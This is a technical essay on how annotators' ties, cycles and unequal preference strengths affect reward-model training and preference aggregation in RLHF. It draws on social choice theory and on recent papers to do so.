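*Tiebreaking Compensation* requires the result to stay the same when two voters who are indifferent between the same options break the tie in opposite directions. Half credit satisfies this requirement, but dropping ties does not. If two of the 90 indifferent annotators choose, one for each response, the vote goes from 9–1 to 10–2. Half credit still gives 54 to 46, but dropping ties shrinks the reward gap from 2.20 to $\log 5$, about 1.61.

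*Neutral Indifference* requires that adding a voter who is indifferent among all options changes nothing. Dropping ties satisfies this. Giving ties half credit also leaves the ranking unchanged, but each indifferent annotator shrinks the gaps between rewards.

Ding and colleagues prove that a rule uses only margins if and only if it satisfies Tiebreaking Compensation and Neutral Indifference. This assumes *homogeneity*, which means that replacing each voter with several identical ones doesn't change the result. Preferential Equality then follows from Tiebreaking Compensation when voters may submit any weak order. Preferential Equality must be assumed separately when ties can occur only at the bottom of a ballot, as in political elections where voters leave some candidates unranked.

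*An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) shows that Neutral Indifference follows from homogeneity if two voters with opposite rankings always cancel out. By homogeneity, doubling the electorate doesn't change the result, but it turns one indifferent voter into two. A fully tied ballot is its own opposite, so these two voters cancel out and can be removed. Halving the remaining electorate, which also preserves the result, gives the original election without the indifferent voter.

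### Why reward gaps cannot meet all three

The theorem about margins applies to any kind of output, including rewards, and this creates a problem. Suppose there are two responses, 54 annotators prefer A and 46 prefer B, and the method satisfies Tiebreaking Compensation, Neutral Indifference and homogeneity. By Tiebreaking Compensation, replacing 46 votes for A and 46 for B with 92 ties doesn't change the reward gap. By Neutral Indifference, removing those 92 annotators doesn't change it either. This leaves eight votes for A and none for B, which by homogeneity give the same gap as one vote for A, so a 54–46 split produces the same reward gap as a single vote.

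A 90–10 vote reduces to a single vote for A in the same way. The method must therefore give both votes the same gap, even though one majority is far larger than the other. So any method that gives the 90–10 vote a larger gap must violate at least one of the three conditions:

- Dropping ties violates Tiebreaking Compensation.
- Half credit violates Neutral Indifference, as does Davidson's model with a fixed tie parameter.
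- A gap proportional to the raw margin, 8 against 80, violates homogeneity.

Developers therefore can't choose how to treat ties on formal grounds alone. Neutral Indifference suits annotators who report a tie to abstain, but not those who report one to say the two options are equally good.

Ding and colleagues extend the same classification to voters who find some options incomparable. They still define the margin from strict preferences alone, so a rule that uses only margins treats an incomparable pair the same as a tied one. Developers who want to treat the two differently need a method that uses more than margins.

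### Margins or winning votes

Voting theorists disagree about how to measure the strength of a majority when some voters are indifferent. Some use the margin, and others use *winning votes*, the number of people on the larger side. A vote of 20 to 0 with 80 ties has a margin of 20 and 20 winning votes. A vote of 55 to 45 has a margin of 10 but 55 winning votes. Without ties, a larger margin always means more winning votes, so the two measures rank majorities in the same order.

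The choice between margins and winning votes matters for rules such as Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the weakest. Both versions of Minimax elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, so they can disagree only when there isn't. In the 2007 council election in Glasgow's Govan ward, Minimax would elect Dornan with margins and Flanagan with winning votes. Ding and colleagues looked for such disagreements in four databases.

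| Database | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner | Share of those with different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting | 974 | 205 | 3% |
| CIVS online polls | 22,477 | 6,050 | 9% |
| PrefLib political elections | 364 | 1 | 100% |
| Otis political elections | 458 | 2 | 50% |

The last two percentages each represent one election. Even among the online polls, the versions disagree in only about 2% of all cases, so the choice between them rarely affects who wins an election. The choice is more likely to matter for reward models, because Bradley–Terry training does not always rank the Condorcet winner first.

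One argument for winning votes is that they count the people a decision would override. Going against the 55–45 majority overrides 55 people, while going against the 20–0 majority overrides 20. Ding and colleagues favour margins. Minimax satisfies both Tiebreaking Compensation and *Positive Involvement* with margins, but violates both with winning votes. Positive Involvement requires that a winning candidate still wins when a voter who ranks that candidate first is added. The arguments for margins seem stronger, since it is hard to justify a rule under which gaining a supporter can make a candidate lose.

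Winning votes and dropping ties both use the counts of strict preferences, but they treat a small, one-sided majority in opposite ways. By margins, a vote of 9 to 1 with 90 ties is as strong as a vote of 54 to 46 with no ties. By winning votes, the second is six times as strong, because 54 annotators chose the winner instead of 9. Dropping ties gives the first a reward gap about 14 times as large. So knowing what information a rule uses isn't enough to tell whether it favours the few who have a preference.

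### Universal indifference and an even split

Half credit gives each response 50 votes whether all 100 annotators report a tie or 50 prefer A and 50 prefer B. The loss is therefore the same in both cases, and the reward gap between A and B that minimizes it is zero.

But developers might want the model to act differently in these two cases. Either response will do when everyone is indifferent, but when people are evenly split, either one goes against the preference of half of them, and it may be better to ask the user or present both views.

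Dropping ties makes training treat an even split and universal indifference differently, but not in a useful way. The even split provides 100 labels that hold the gap near zero, while universal indifference provides none, so its gap depends entirely on other comparisons and could become large. Under Rao–Kupper, universal indifference has the stronger effect, because 100 ties pull the gap towards zero twice as hard as an even split. But a gap of zero looks the same in the finished reward model, whichever labels produced it.

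Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which can detect some disagreement because it gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one number. They tested it on data that combined judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, without recording which was which. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful response the higher score on 25% of prompts designed to defeat safety training. One version of their method, which scores each response by the low end of its range, reduced this to 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

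Even this method can't recover the information lost when ties are converted to half credit. A group in which everyone is indifferent among all responses produces the same training data as a group in which half the annotators rank the responses in one order and half in the reverse order, because every pair is split 50–50 after conversion. Any model fitted to these data must therefore treat the two groups alike. Developers have to keep the tie labels separate if they want to know which group they have.

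### Losses for other voting rules

Developers who don't want a Borda ranking can change the labels or the loss. Halpern and colleagues note that many projects replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before fitting the reward model. This produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. The effect of reported ties then depends on how the majority is defined. In the three-response example, if only the ten decisive votes count, A beats C and ranks level with B. If "tie" can be the majority label, A and C are tied and B ranks first.

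*Differential Voting* instead changes the loss. One of its two new losses approximates the *Kemeny rule*, which chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. If $d$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

$$\sigma(-d/\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a smoothing parameter. This is close to 0 when the model orders the pair as the annotator did and close to 1 when it doesn't. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps growing as a mistake gets larger, the Kemeny loss never exceeds 1, so in effect it counts mistakes. The paper proves that it becomes an exact count as $\tau$ approaches zero.

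The other loss is meant to approximate the Copeland rule:

$$-\tanh\left(k\left[\sigma(d/\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right]\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}d^2$$

The first term levels off once the model clearly favours the chosen response, and $k$ controls how abruptly. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the gap from growing without limit. The paper proves that, for a single pair, the best gap always favours the majority's choice.

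With more than two responses, though, this loss does not seem to implement the Copeland rule. Copeland uses only which side won each vote, but averaging the loss over annotators multiplies the first term by the margin. When $k$ is large and $\lambda$ is small, the total loss is essentially the sum of the margins of the majorities the ranking contradicts, which is what the Kemeny rule minimises. When $\lambda$ is large, the gaps are small, so the first term is nearly linear and the best rewards are proportional to total margins, which gives a Borda ranking. The paper's limit theorem for Copeland counts the opponents a response beats according to the learned rewards, not according to the annotators.

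The experiments used artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, with one free reward for each option and no language model. When the data mixed groups with different preferences, Bradley–Terry training often failed to rank the Condorcet winner first. The Kemeny loss always ranked it first, and the other loss did when the winner was stable. Copeland and Kemeny both elect a Condorcet winner, so we cannot tell from these results which of the two rules a loss follows.

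Labels in *Differential Voting* always name a winner, but half credit is easy to add. For the Kemeny loss, a tie contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(-d/\tau) + \sigma(d/\tau)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the gap is. Ties therefore have no effect on training, and half credit and dropping ties become the same treatment. In the three-response example, A and B both beat C and are level with each other, so the Kemeny loss gives no reason to rank either first.

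This loss uses only margins and has the problem with reward gaps described above. For a single pair, any majority, whether 54–46 or 90–10, pushes the gap towards infinity, so something other than the votes has to determine its size. The Kemeny loss may work well for choosing an order, but it is a poor way to decide how strongly the policy should favour one response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers instead train a model to predict the vote on each pair, then apply a voting rule to the predictions. They show that this approach can implement Copeland, but that Borda is the only rule based on points for rank positions that it can implement. A model trained on half-credit data predicts only margins as a share of annotators, so developers could not use winning votes. A model that predicts separate shares for A, B and a tie would support every rule in Ding and colleagues' classification,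 and developers could change the rule without collecting new labels.

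## When tied preferences give an incoherent reward

A reward model has to place all responses on one scale. Some sets of labels don't fit any such scale, even if every annotator answers carefully and developers keep every tie. In other cases a suitable scale exists, but the reward model is too simple to represent it.

### Small differences that add up

Suppose all annotators report a tie between A and B and another between B and C, but prefer A to C. As with the row of coffee cups, two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, therefore dropped the usual assumption that indifference is transitive. In Luce's model, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ only if

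$$u(x) > u(y) + \delta$$

where $u$ measures how much the person values each option and $\delta$ is the smallest difference the person can notice. If neither option is ahead by more than $\delta$, the person reports a tie. Luce called this pattern a *semiorder*, though *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) traces the model back to work by Wiener in 1915.

Half credit gives A and B equal shares, B and C equal shares, and A every vote against C. By symmetry the two neighbouring reward gaps are the same size, $g$, and the best fit satisfies

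$$\sigma(g) + \sigma(2g) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 1$$

which gives $g \approx 0.76$. The reward model therefore puts A above B and B above C, although every annotator called both pairs ties. As a guess about quality this is sensible, because A probably is slightly better than B. But it matches none of the labels. It predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, when nobody chose A, and that A beats C only 82% of the time, when everybody did.

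A tie-aware model can do better if its threshold is large enough. The Rao–Kupper model is Luce's model with random error added, so a gap below the threshold makes a tie likely, and a gap twice as large can produce a clear win. With a threshold of 3, the best neighbouring gaps are about 2.0. The model then gives each tie a probability of 72% and A's win over C a probability of 74%, so each observed label is the most likely one for its pair. But at $\theta = 3$, the setting Chen and colleagues used, the threshold is only 1.1, and the fitted model gives a win for A over B a slightly higher probability than a tie.

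Both treatments depend on somebody comparing A with C. If developers pair only neighbours, every label is a tie, and half credit gives all three responses the same reward. With a thousand cups of coffee compared this way, the first and the last would score the same. If someone does compare A with C, dropping ties leaves only that label, so the A–C gap grows without limit and B has no labels.

One annotator can even produce a strict cycle by judging on more than one criterion. Take three replies to a medical question, scored out of ten:

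| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 7 |

The annotator judges by accuracy, but treats a one-point difference as a tie and breaks it by warmth. A beats B and B beats C on warmth, while C beats A on accuracy. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) cites a result by Yew-Kwang Ng that a threshold on a single criterion can make ties intransitive but not strict preferences, and shows that thresholds on several criteria can create strict cycles like this one. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a tiebreaker of this kind for the hopping robot, so a contractor who followed it perfectly could have produced a cycle.

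Each reply in the cycle has one win and one loss, so Bradley–Terry training gives all three the same reward. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) describes a method that learns several rewards in order of priority, each with its own threshold. It compares two replies on the next reward only when their difference on the current one is within that reward's threshold. This method can represent the cycle, which the paper shows is impossible with a single reward and threshold.

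### Majorities that cycle

A group can have cyclic preferences even when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose 100 annotators have these views of three responses:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |
| 90 | All three tied |

Among annotators with a preference, A beats B by 6 to 4, B beats C by 8 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 4. A reward that agreed with all three majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible.

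Training still returns a reward. With half credit, B gets 0.027, A gets 0 and C gets −0.027. B ranks first, as it does under the Borda count, even though more annotators prefer A to B than B to A. If developers drop the ties, the order stays the same and the rewards become ten times as large. Counting the 90 indifferent annotators therefore only makes training push the policy towards B less strongly.

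The direction depends on which pairs developers collect. In this example, A gets the highest reward if nobody compares A with C, B does if nobody compares A with B, and C does if nobody compares B with C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes the same point about cycles in general.

Cycles may be common. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a proof that even with only three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. They assume strict preferences and say in a footnote that ties "can be resolved arbitrarily". But resolving ties arbitrarily can create cycles. Suppose everyone is indifferent among three responses and picks at random on each pair. Leaving aside exact draws, the majorities can form eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles.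 So a quarter of such triples would show a cycle that reflects nobody's preferences.

Resolving ties arbitrarily can also decide which response ranks first. Xiao and colleagues show that when each pair has at most one label, Bradley–Terry training gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. But in such data, an arbitrarily resolved tie counts as a complete victory for one response.

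### Choosing by lottery

If no response beats all the others, a policy can choose among several at random. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected margin. One way to find it is to imagine a game in which two players each choose a response, and the player whose response wins the head-to-head vote gains its margin. A maximal lottery is a way of mixing responses that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. If $M$ is the table of margins, the lottery $p$ satisfies

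$$p^{\top} M q \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q$$

In the cycle above, the margins are 2 for A over B, 6 for B over C, and 2 for C over A. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery gives A a probability of 60% and B and C 20% each. Against an opponent who always plays C, for example, the expected margin is $0.6 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times 6 = 0$.

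The lottery favours A, whereas the reward model ranked B first. B's high Borda score comes mostly from its large win over C. In the lottery, that win counts against C, which helps A because A loses only to C.

The 90 ties have no effect on the lottery, because they add nothing to any margin. With only two responses, the lottery always chooses the one that more people prefer, whether the vote is nine to one with 90 ties or 54 to 46 with no ties.

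A maximal lottery also assigns probability 1 to a Condorcet winner, and adding near-copies of a losing response can't change that. In the earlier example where two paraphrases of B moved A from second place to first under Borda, the lottery would have chosen A with or without the paraphrases.

Developers can approximate a maximal lottery without a reward model. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the policy plays this game against an opponent policy, and training looks for an equilibrium. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the solution is the maximal lottery if the policy's score for playing $a$ against $b$ is

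$$P(a \succ b) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(a \sim b)$$

where $\sim$ means indifference. This is half credit. They note that the standard objective leaves out the second term.

That omission matters if developers record ties and count only strict wins. Suppose nine annotators prefer A, one prefers B and 90 report ties, and the policy plays A with probability $q$. It scores $0.01(1-q)$ against an opponent who always plays A, since identical responses earn nothing, and $0.09q$ against one who always plays B. The policy maximizes the smaller of these scores by setting $q = 0.1$, so it would choose the less popular response 90% of the time. With half credit, it always chooses A. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also show that forced choice gives the right lottery if indifferent annotators pick at random.

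Dropping ties is risky here too. Suppose separate groups of 100 annotators judge each pair: A beats B by 55 to 45, C beats A by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 10 to 0 with 90 ties. All three margins are 10 votes, so the maximal lottery chooses each response with probability 1/3. If the ties are dropped, B's win over C becomes unanimous, and the lottery chooses A 83% of the time.

In practice, the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point makes the size of the majority matter again. With penalty weight $\beta$, the equilibrium policy is

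$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \text{ beats } \pi^*)/\beta}$$

With only two responses, if A's share of the vote is $s$, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(s - 1/2)/\beta}$. For the nine-to-one vote with 90 ties and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 1.5 if each tie counts as half a vote for each response, and about 55 if ties are dropped. The treatment of ties still matters a lot, but much less than with a Bradley–Terry reward, where the factors were 5 and 3.5 billion. At this $\beta$, the largest possible factor is about 148, which requires a unanimous vote.

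### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested lotteries by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour from red, blue and green. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population for each test. They trained one copy with ordinary RLHF and another with a self-play method that approximates a maximal lottery.

| Population | RLHF | Lottery method |
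|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 rank blue, red, green; 2 of 5 rank red, green, blue | Red | Blue |
| The same people without green as an option | Blue | Blue |
| A symmetric three-way cycle | Green | About 33% each |

In the first test, a majority ranks blue first, but red has the higher Borda score, 7 to 6. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, reverses RLHF's choice. In the cycle, all three colours have equal Borda scores, so small chance variations in training led the RLHF policy to choose green.

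These results confirm the theory in a setting where it should hold almost exactly, because each colour is one word, the rankings are known, and no simulated person is indifferent. Without indifferent people, the experiments do not test the half-credit term. An arbitrary choice of green is a problem only because people disagree, since always naming green would go against nobody's preference if everyone were indifferent.

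### What a lottery gives up

Pásztor and colleagues object that randomness is undesirable when people need consistent and reliable answers. Two users with the same medical question could get different advice because the annotators' preferences formed a cycle. Language models usually sample their responses, but here the variation would be part of the objective, and reducing it would move the policy away from the lottery.

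A lottery also doesn't rank responses. If A is the Condorcet winner, the second-best response and a dangerous one both get probability 0. Developers often use rewards to filter training data or pick the best of several samples. A lottery's probabilities are of little use for either, so developers would need to keep the model that predicts each head-to-head vote.

As an alternative, Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which a *leader* commits to a response, and a *follower* sees it and tries to produce one that people would prefer. Without a penalty, the leader has no reason to randomise, and its best choice is the response whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. With half credit for ties, this choice is the one made by the Minimax rule with margins. In the 100-person cycle, A and B are equally good choices, since each loses only once, by a margin of 2. The follower can then offer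 the response that beats the leader's, which lets an individual user move around the cycle to an answer they like. The method gives consistent first answers, but it still has to break the tie between A and B.

When every margin is zero, any distribution is a maximal lottery, so the votes don't help choose a response. Suppose half the annotators rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if half ranked B, A, C and half C, A, B. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) shows that some measures of disagreement need information about three options at a time, and proposes recording how often people rank each member of a larger set first. Asking for the best of the three responses would tell these two groups apart, because nobody in the first would choose B and nobody in the second would choose A.

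### Rewards that overrule everyone

Restricted reward models can go wrong even when all annotators agree. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies *linear* rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features of a response. Training only the last layer of a reward model gives a reward of this kind. In this setting, each annotator's ranking also comes from a weighted sum, so the model could represent any one annotator perfectly.

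An example based on their construction uses two features:

| Reply | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

Three-quarters of annotators value detail and warmth equally. The rest want less detail and don't care about warmth. Developers train the reward only on responses A, B and C. The majority ranks them A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A, so the best fit puts A 0.76 above B and B 0.76 above C. A has one more point of detail than B and the same warmth, so detail must have a weight of 0.76. B has one more point of both detail and warmth than C, but the gap is still 0.76, so warmth gets a weight of zero.

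Everyone prefers D to C, but the reward model scores D 0.76 lower. The majority prefers D because it has two more points of warmth and only one less of detail, and the minority prefers it because it is shorter.

Training on D as well would fix this example, but Ge and colleagues prove that more data isn't a general solution. The failure can occur even when the model has every annotator's full ranking of every response. In their proof, they add a near-copy of each of the three responses and have every annotator prefer the copy of C to C. Since the two are almost identical, the labels comparing them barely affect the weights, which still depend on the larger disagreements among A, B and C. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses. Replacing the votes with majority labels doesn't help, since no linear method that uses only the direction of each majority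 can guarantee weak Pareto.

More flexible reward models can fail in the same way. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters. Their construction for polynomials uses enough disputed responses to determine the whole polynomial, then adds a near-copy that everyone ranks the other way. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind language models.

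These are worst cases, because Hollender and Kraiczy fix the model first and then choose responses that make it fail. This takes 8 responses for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. The two responses that the model gets wrong are also nearly identical, so their rewards barely differ. The more worrying case in practice is probably D, an unfamiliar response that the model scores using weights it learned from other disagreements.

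### Repairing unanimity

For linear rewards, the right distribution of comparisons can solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training satisfies weak Pareto, even for unseen responses, if the feature differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often. The proof considers a reward that goes against a change everyone likes. Rotating its weight vector towards that change brings it closer to every annotator's weight vector and lowers every annotator's share of the loss, so the original reward wasn't the best fit.

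The guarantee fails when comparisons in some directions involve larger differences than in others. Developers can rescale the differences to equal length, but they may need to reweight comparisons or collect more to cover all directions evenly. Even coverage is hard to achieve because real embeddings have thousands of dimensions.

Ge and colleagues instead change the voting rule. Their method considers only linear rewards that respect every unanimous preference. Among those, it puts the response with the best Copeland score first if it can, then fills each later place the same way. Such a reward always exists, because each annotator's own ranking respects every preference they all share.

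### One indifferent annotator

Both papers exclude ties. Ge and colleagues have annotators submit strict rankings, and Hollender and Kraiczy assume no annotator is indifferent between any two candidates. This matters because weak Pareto does not apply to a pair if even one annotator is indifferent. If 99 annotators prefer A to B and one reports a tie, only strong Pareto requires A to rank higher.

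The linear example violates strong Pareto. Suppose a reply E has the same detail as C but more warmth. Three-quarters of annotators prefer E and the rest are indifferent, so strong Pareto requires a higher reward for E. But the model gives warmth no weight, so it scores E and C equally. Weak Pareto doesn't apply to this pair because it requires every annotator to strictly prefer E.

Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. They argue that unanimity is more realistic with a few principles than with many people. But principles will often produce ties. For example, one bread recipe may be more helpful than another but equally harmless, and weak Pareto would not require the reward to rank the more helpful one higher. Strong Pareto therefore seems more relevant for this use.

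The repairs extend easily to strong Pareto. With uniform data, if everyone likes some change, the fitted weights are a positive combination of all the annotators' weights, so any change that some annotators like and none dislikes raises the reward. Ge and colleagues' method could also require the reward to satisfy strong Pareto, because adding up all the annotators' weights always gives a linear reward that does.

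If each response has its own reward, all annotators compare every pair, and each annotator has a consistent weak order, the usual treatments of ties satisfy strong Pareto. When nobody ranks B above A and at least one annotator ranks A above B, A has at least as many wins as B against any third response and no more losses. A also has the only wins between the two, so it must get the higher reward under half credit. The same argument works if developers drop ties. Forced choice has no such guarantee, because a small bias among indifferent annotators can put B ahead even when nobody prefers it.

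### Leaving disputed pairs unranked

Developers could rank only the pairs on which enough people agree, rather than settle every disagreement. Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, sort options into tiers and compare only options in different tiers. The user sets a limit on the share of people who may dissent, from zero to just under half. One option can be in a higher tier than another only if the share of people who do not prefer it is within that limit.

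The algorithm draws an arrow from $i$ to $j$ whenever too many people would object to placing $j$ above $i$. If the arrows lead from one option to another and back, both go in the same tier, so a majority cycle becomes a single tier. The method does not compare options within a tier, so sharing a tier does not mean they are equal.

In tests on five datasets, the method found a complete ranking for only one, which covered 5,000 people's preferences among ten kinds of sushi. Each comparison in that ranking could overrule up to 48% of people. When the researchers removed or reversed 10% of the individual preferences, none of the selective comparisons flipped. In the same test, up to 46% of the Kemeny rule's comparisons flipped in a ranking of 20 law schools based on five sources.

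The method counts a tie as dissent from ranking A above B and also from ranking B above A. If nine annotators prefer A, one prefers B and 90 report ties, 91% do not prefer A, so the method leaves the pair unranked at any permitted limit. It also leaves the pair unranked if nine prefer A and 91 report ties, although strong Pareto would rank A first. At a limit of zero, a single indifferent annotator prevents a comparison, as under weak Pareto.

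This caution guards against missing preferences. Kadekodi and colleagues recommend recording those as ties too, and prove that any comparison the method then makes will hold whatever the missing preferences turn out to be. But when someone has compared two responses and values them equally, their tie doesn't hide a preference, and the method still treats them as someone who might oppose either one.

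The method can also withhold comparisons that everyone agrees on. When all annotators tie A with B and B with C but prefer A to C, each tie creates arrows in both directions, so all three responses end up in one tier. This avoids an incoherent ranking, but it discards the preference for A over C, which is the only clear preference in the data.

### Training a policy on a partial order

Kadekodi and colleagues used their method to train a classifier that detects toxic chatbot conversations. They combined five people's labels and tested the classifier against the judgments of 118 others. Its average error was 39.9%, compared with 44.5% for one trained on Borda labels. The researchers dropped "unsure" answers before combining the labels, so this test provides little evidence about people with no opinion.

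A policy is harder to train this way, because it has to give every response some probability. Developers could train a reward model only on pairs from different tiers. The reward model would still score responses within a tier, and the gaps between those scores would come from other comparisons, as they do when developers drop ties. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) takes a related approach, identifying pairs on which annotators disagree and reducing the influence of those pairs on training.

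Alternatively, developers could give each tier one reward. This is always possible, because tiers form a weak order. The formula for the trained policy implies that two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. If the starting model produces A nine times as often as B, the trained one will too. Declining to compare A and B therefore preserves any bias towards one side of the dispute that the starting model acquired from its data and training methods. A developer who wants a neutral policy would have to define neutral behaviour, for example as choosing evenly within the top tier, presenting both views or asking the user.

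Sparse data is a further obstacle because many preference datasets have one label per pair, so most annotators' preferences on any pair are missing. If developers recorded every missing preference as a tie, the method would put all responses to a prompt in the same tier, and the policy would learn nothing from the labels.

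## Whether minority values survive an indifferent majority

A pairwise vote counts how many people prefer each response, but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Its developers ask customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time but deprives low-income students of information they need to plan how to pay for college.

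### Ties as a rough measure of intensity

Suppose reply A mentions the grant and reply B leaves it out. Of 100 annotators, 80 value B more by 0.1 units, and 20 value A more by 5 units. In total, A is better by $20 \times 5 - 80 \times 0.1 = 92$ units. But under forced choice, B wins 80 to 20, and its reward is higher than A's by $\log 4$, about 1.39.

Suppose annotators can also report a tie, and do so whenever the difference is below 0.5 units. The 80 then report ties. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A wins 60 to 40, with a gap of about 0.41 in its favour. Forced choice counts every preference as a full vote, so a difference of 0.1 units matters as much as one of 5. Allowing ties reduces the small preferences to zero, so the margin roughly estimates the total difference in value.

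The estimate is crude, as two variations show. In the last row, the indifferent annotators pick at random when they have to choose.

| 80 annotators | 20 annotators | Better in total | Forced choice | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer B by 0.1 | Prefer A by 5 | A, by 92 | B, 80–20 | A, 60–40 |
| Prefer B by 0.6 | Prefer A by 5 | A, by 52 | B, 80–20 | B, 80–20 |
| Indifferent | Prefer A by 0.4 | A, by 8 | A, 60–40 | Level, 50–50 |

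A majority whose preferences are just strong enough to pass the threshold for reporting a tie still outvotes a minority that cares far more. If the minority's preferences are mild, they are lost, because its members report ties like everyone else. Forced choice captures these mild preferences better, as long as the indifferent annotators have no bias toward either option.

The result also depends on everyone using the same threshold. If the 80 in the top row reported ties only below 0.05 units, B would win by 80 to 20 again, although nobody's values had changed. In effect, a tie button treats each person's smallest reportable difference as the same amount of value, so people who report ties readily lose influence.

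People probably set such thresholds differently. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people label each online post as hateful, offensive or normal. Of the 950 test posts on which annotators disagreed, 43% split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels on these posts, more than half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. Many of them seem to have noticed the same things but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

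Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always tell from comparisons alone which response has the higher average value, even with unlimited comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the error in the average can be arbitrarily large even with two annotators and two responses. Ties narrow the possibilities slightly, but a preference of 0.6 units and one of 500 still produce the same label.

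Whether developers should aim for the highest average is also debatable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A tie button limits this risk because each annotator gets at most one vote per comparison, however strongly they feel.

### What other responses reveal

Comparisons with other responses can also indicate how strongly annotators prefer A or B. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' rankings. Suppose the 80 place A at the 45th percentile and B at the 55th, because they rank few responses between the two. The 20 place A at the 95th and B at the 5th. The averages are 55 for A and 45 for B, so A ranks first even under forced choice.

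This depends on which other responses are in the data. If many of them fall between A and B in the majority's view, the 80 might place A at the 10th percentile and B still at the 55th. A's average is then 27, and B ranks first. Percentiles are also bounded, so Borda scores tend to give too little weight to extreme likes and dislikes. But when these differences between people are random noise with the same distribution for every response, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value.

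### Counting only strong preferences

Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, calculate how much it helps to know which preferences are strong. In their model, voters and candidates are points in space, and voters prefer closer candidates. A voting rule's *distortion* is the highest possible ratio between the voters' total distance from the candidate it elects and their total distance from the best candidate.

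Majority voting between two candidates has a distortion of 3. To see why, suppose candidates P and Q are one unit apart, with 49 voters at Q and 51 about halfway between the two, very slightly closer to P. The 51 are nearly indifferent, but their votes elect P, even though the voters' total distance is about 74.5 to P and only about 25.5 to Q.

If voters report a preference only when one candidate is at least twice as close as the other, the 51 in effect abstain and Q wins. This rule has a distortion of 2, so in the worst case, collecting only strong preferences works better than collecting everyone's preference without its strength. If everyone abstains, neither candidate can be much worse than the other, because no voter is more than twice as far from one as from the other.

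The distortion falls further, to 1.83, if each voter names a favourite and marks the preference as strong or weak. This requires the threshold for "strong" to be a ratio of about 2.4, and a strong preference to count as about 2.4 weak ones. The result supports using graded scales, whose grades many pipelines collect and then discard.

These are worst-case results. Preference strength is a ratio of distances, so a voter who is very close to both candidates can have a "strong" preference over a tiny difference. Abramowitz and colleagues assume that everyone applies the same threshold honestly, so their results do not cover annotators who differ in how readily they report ties.

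### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace the Pell Grant problem to *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's labels but that the reward model doesn't see, such as the annotator's income. In distributional preference learning, each response's range of possible rewards reflects this context. One version describes the range as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. When an annotator prefers A to B, the loss is

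$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version divides the reward scale into evenly spaced levels and learns a probability for each level.

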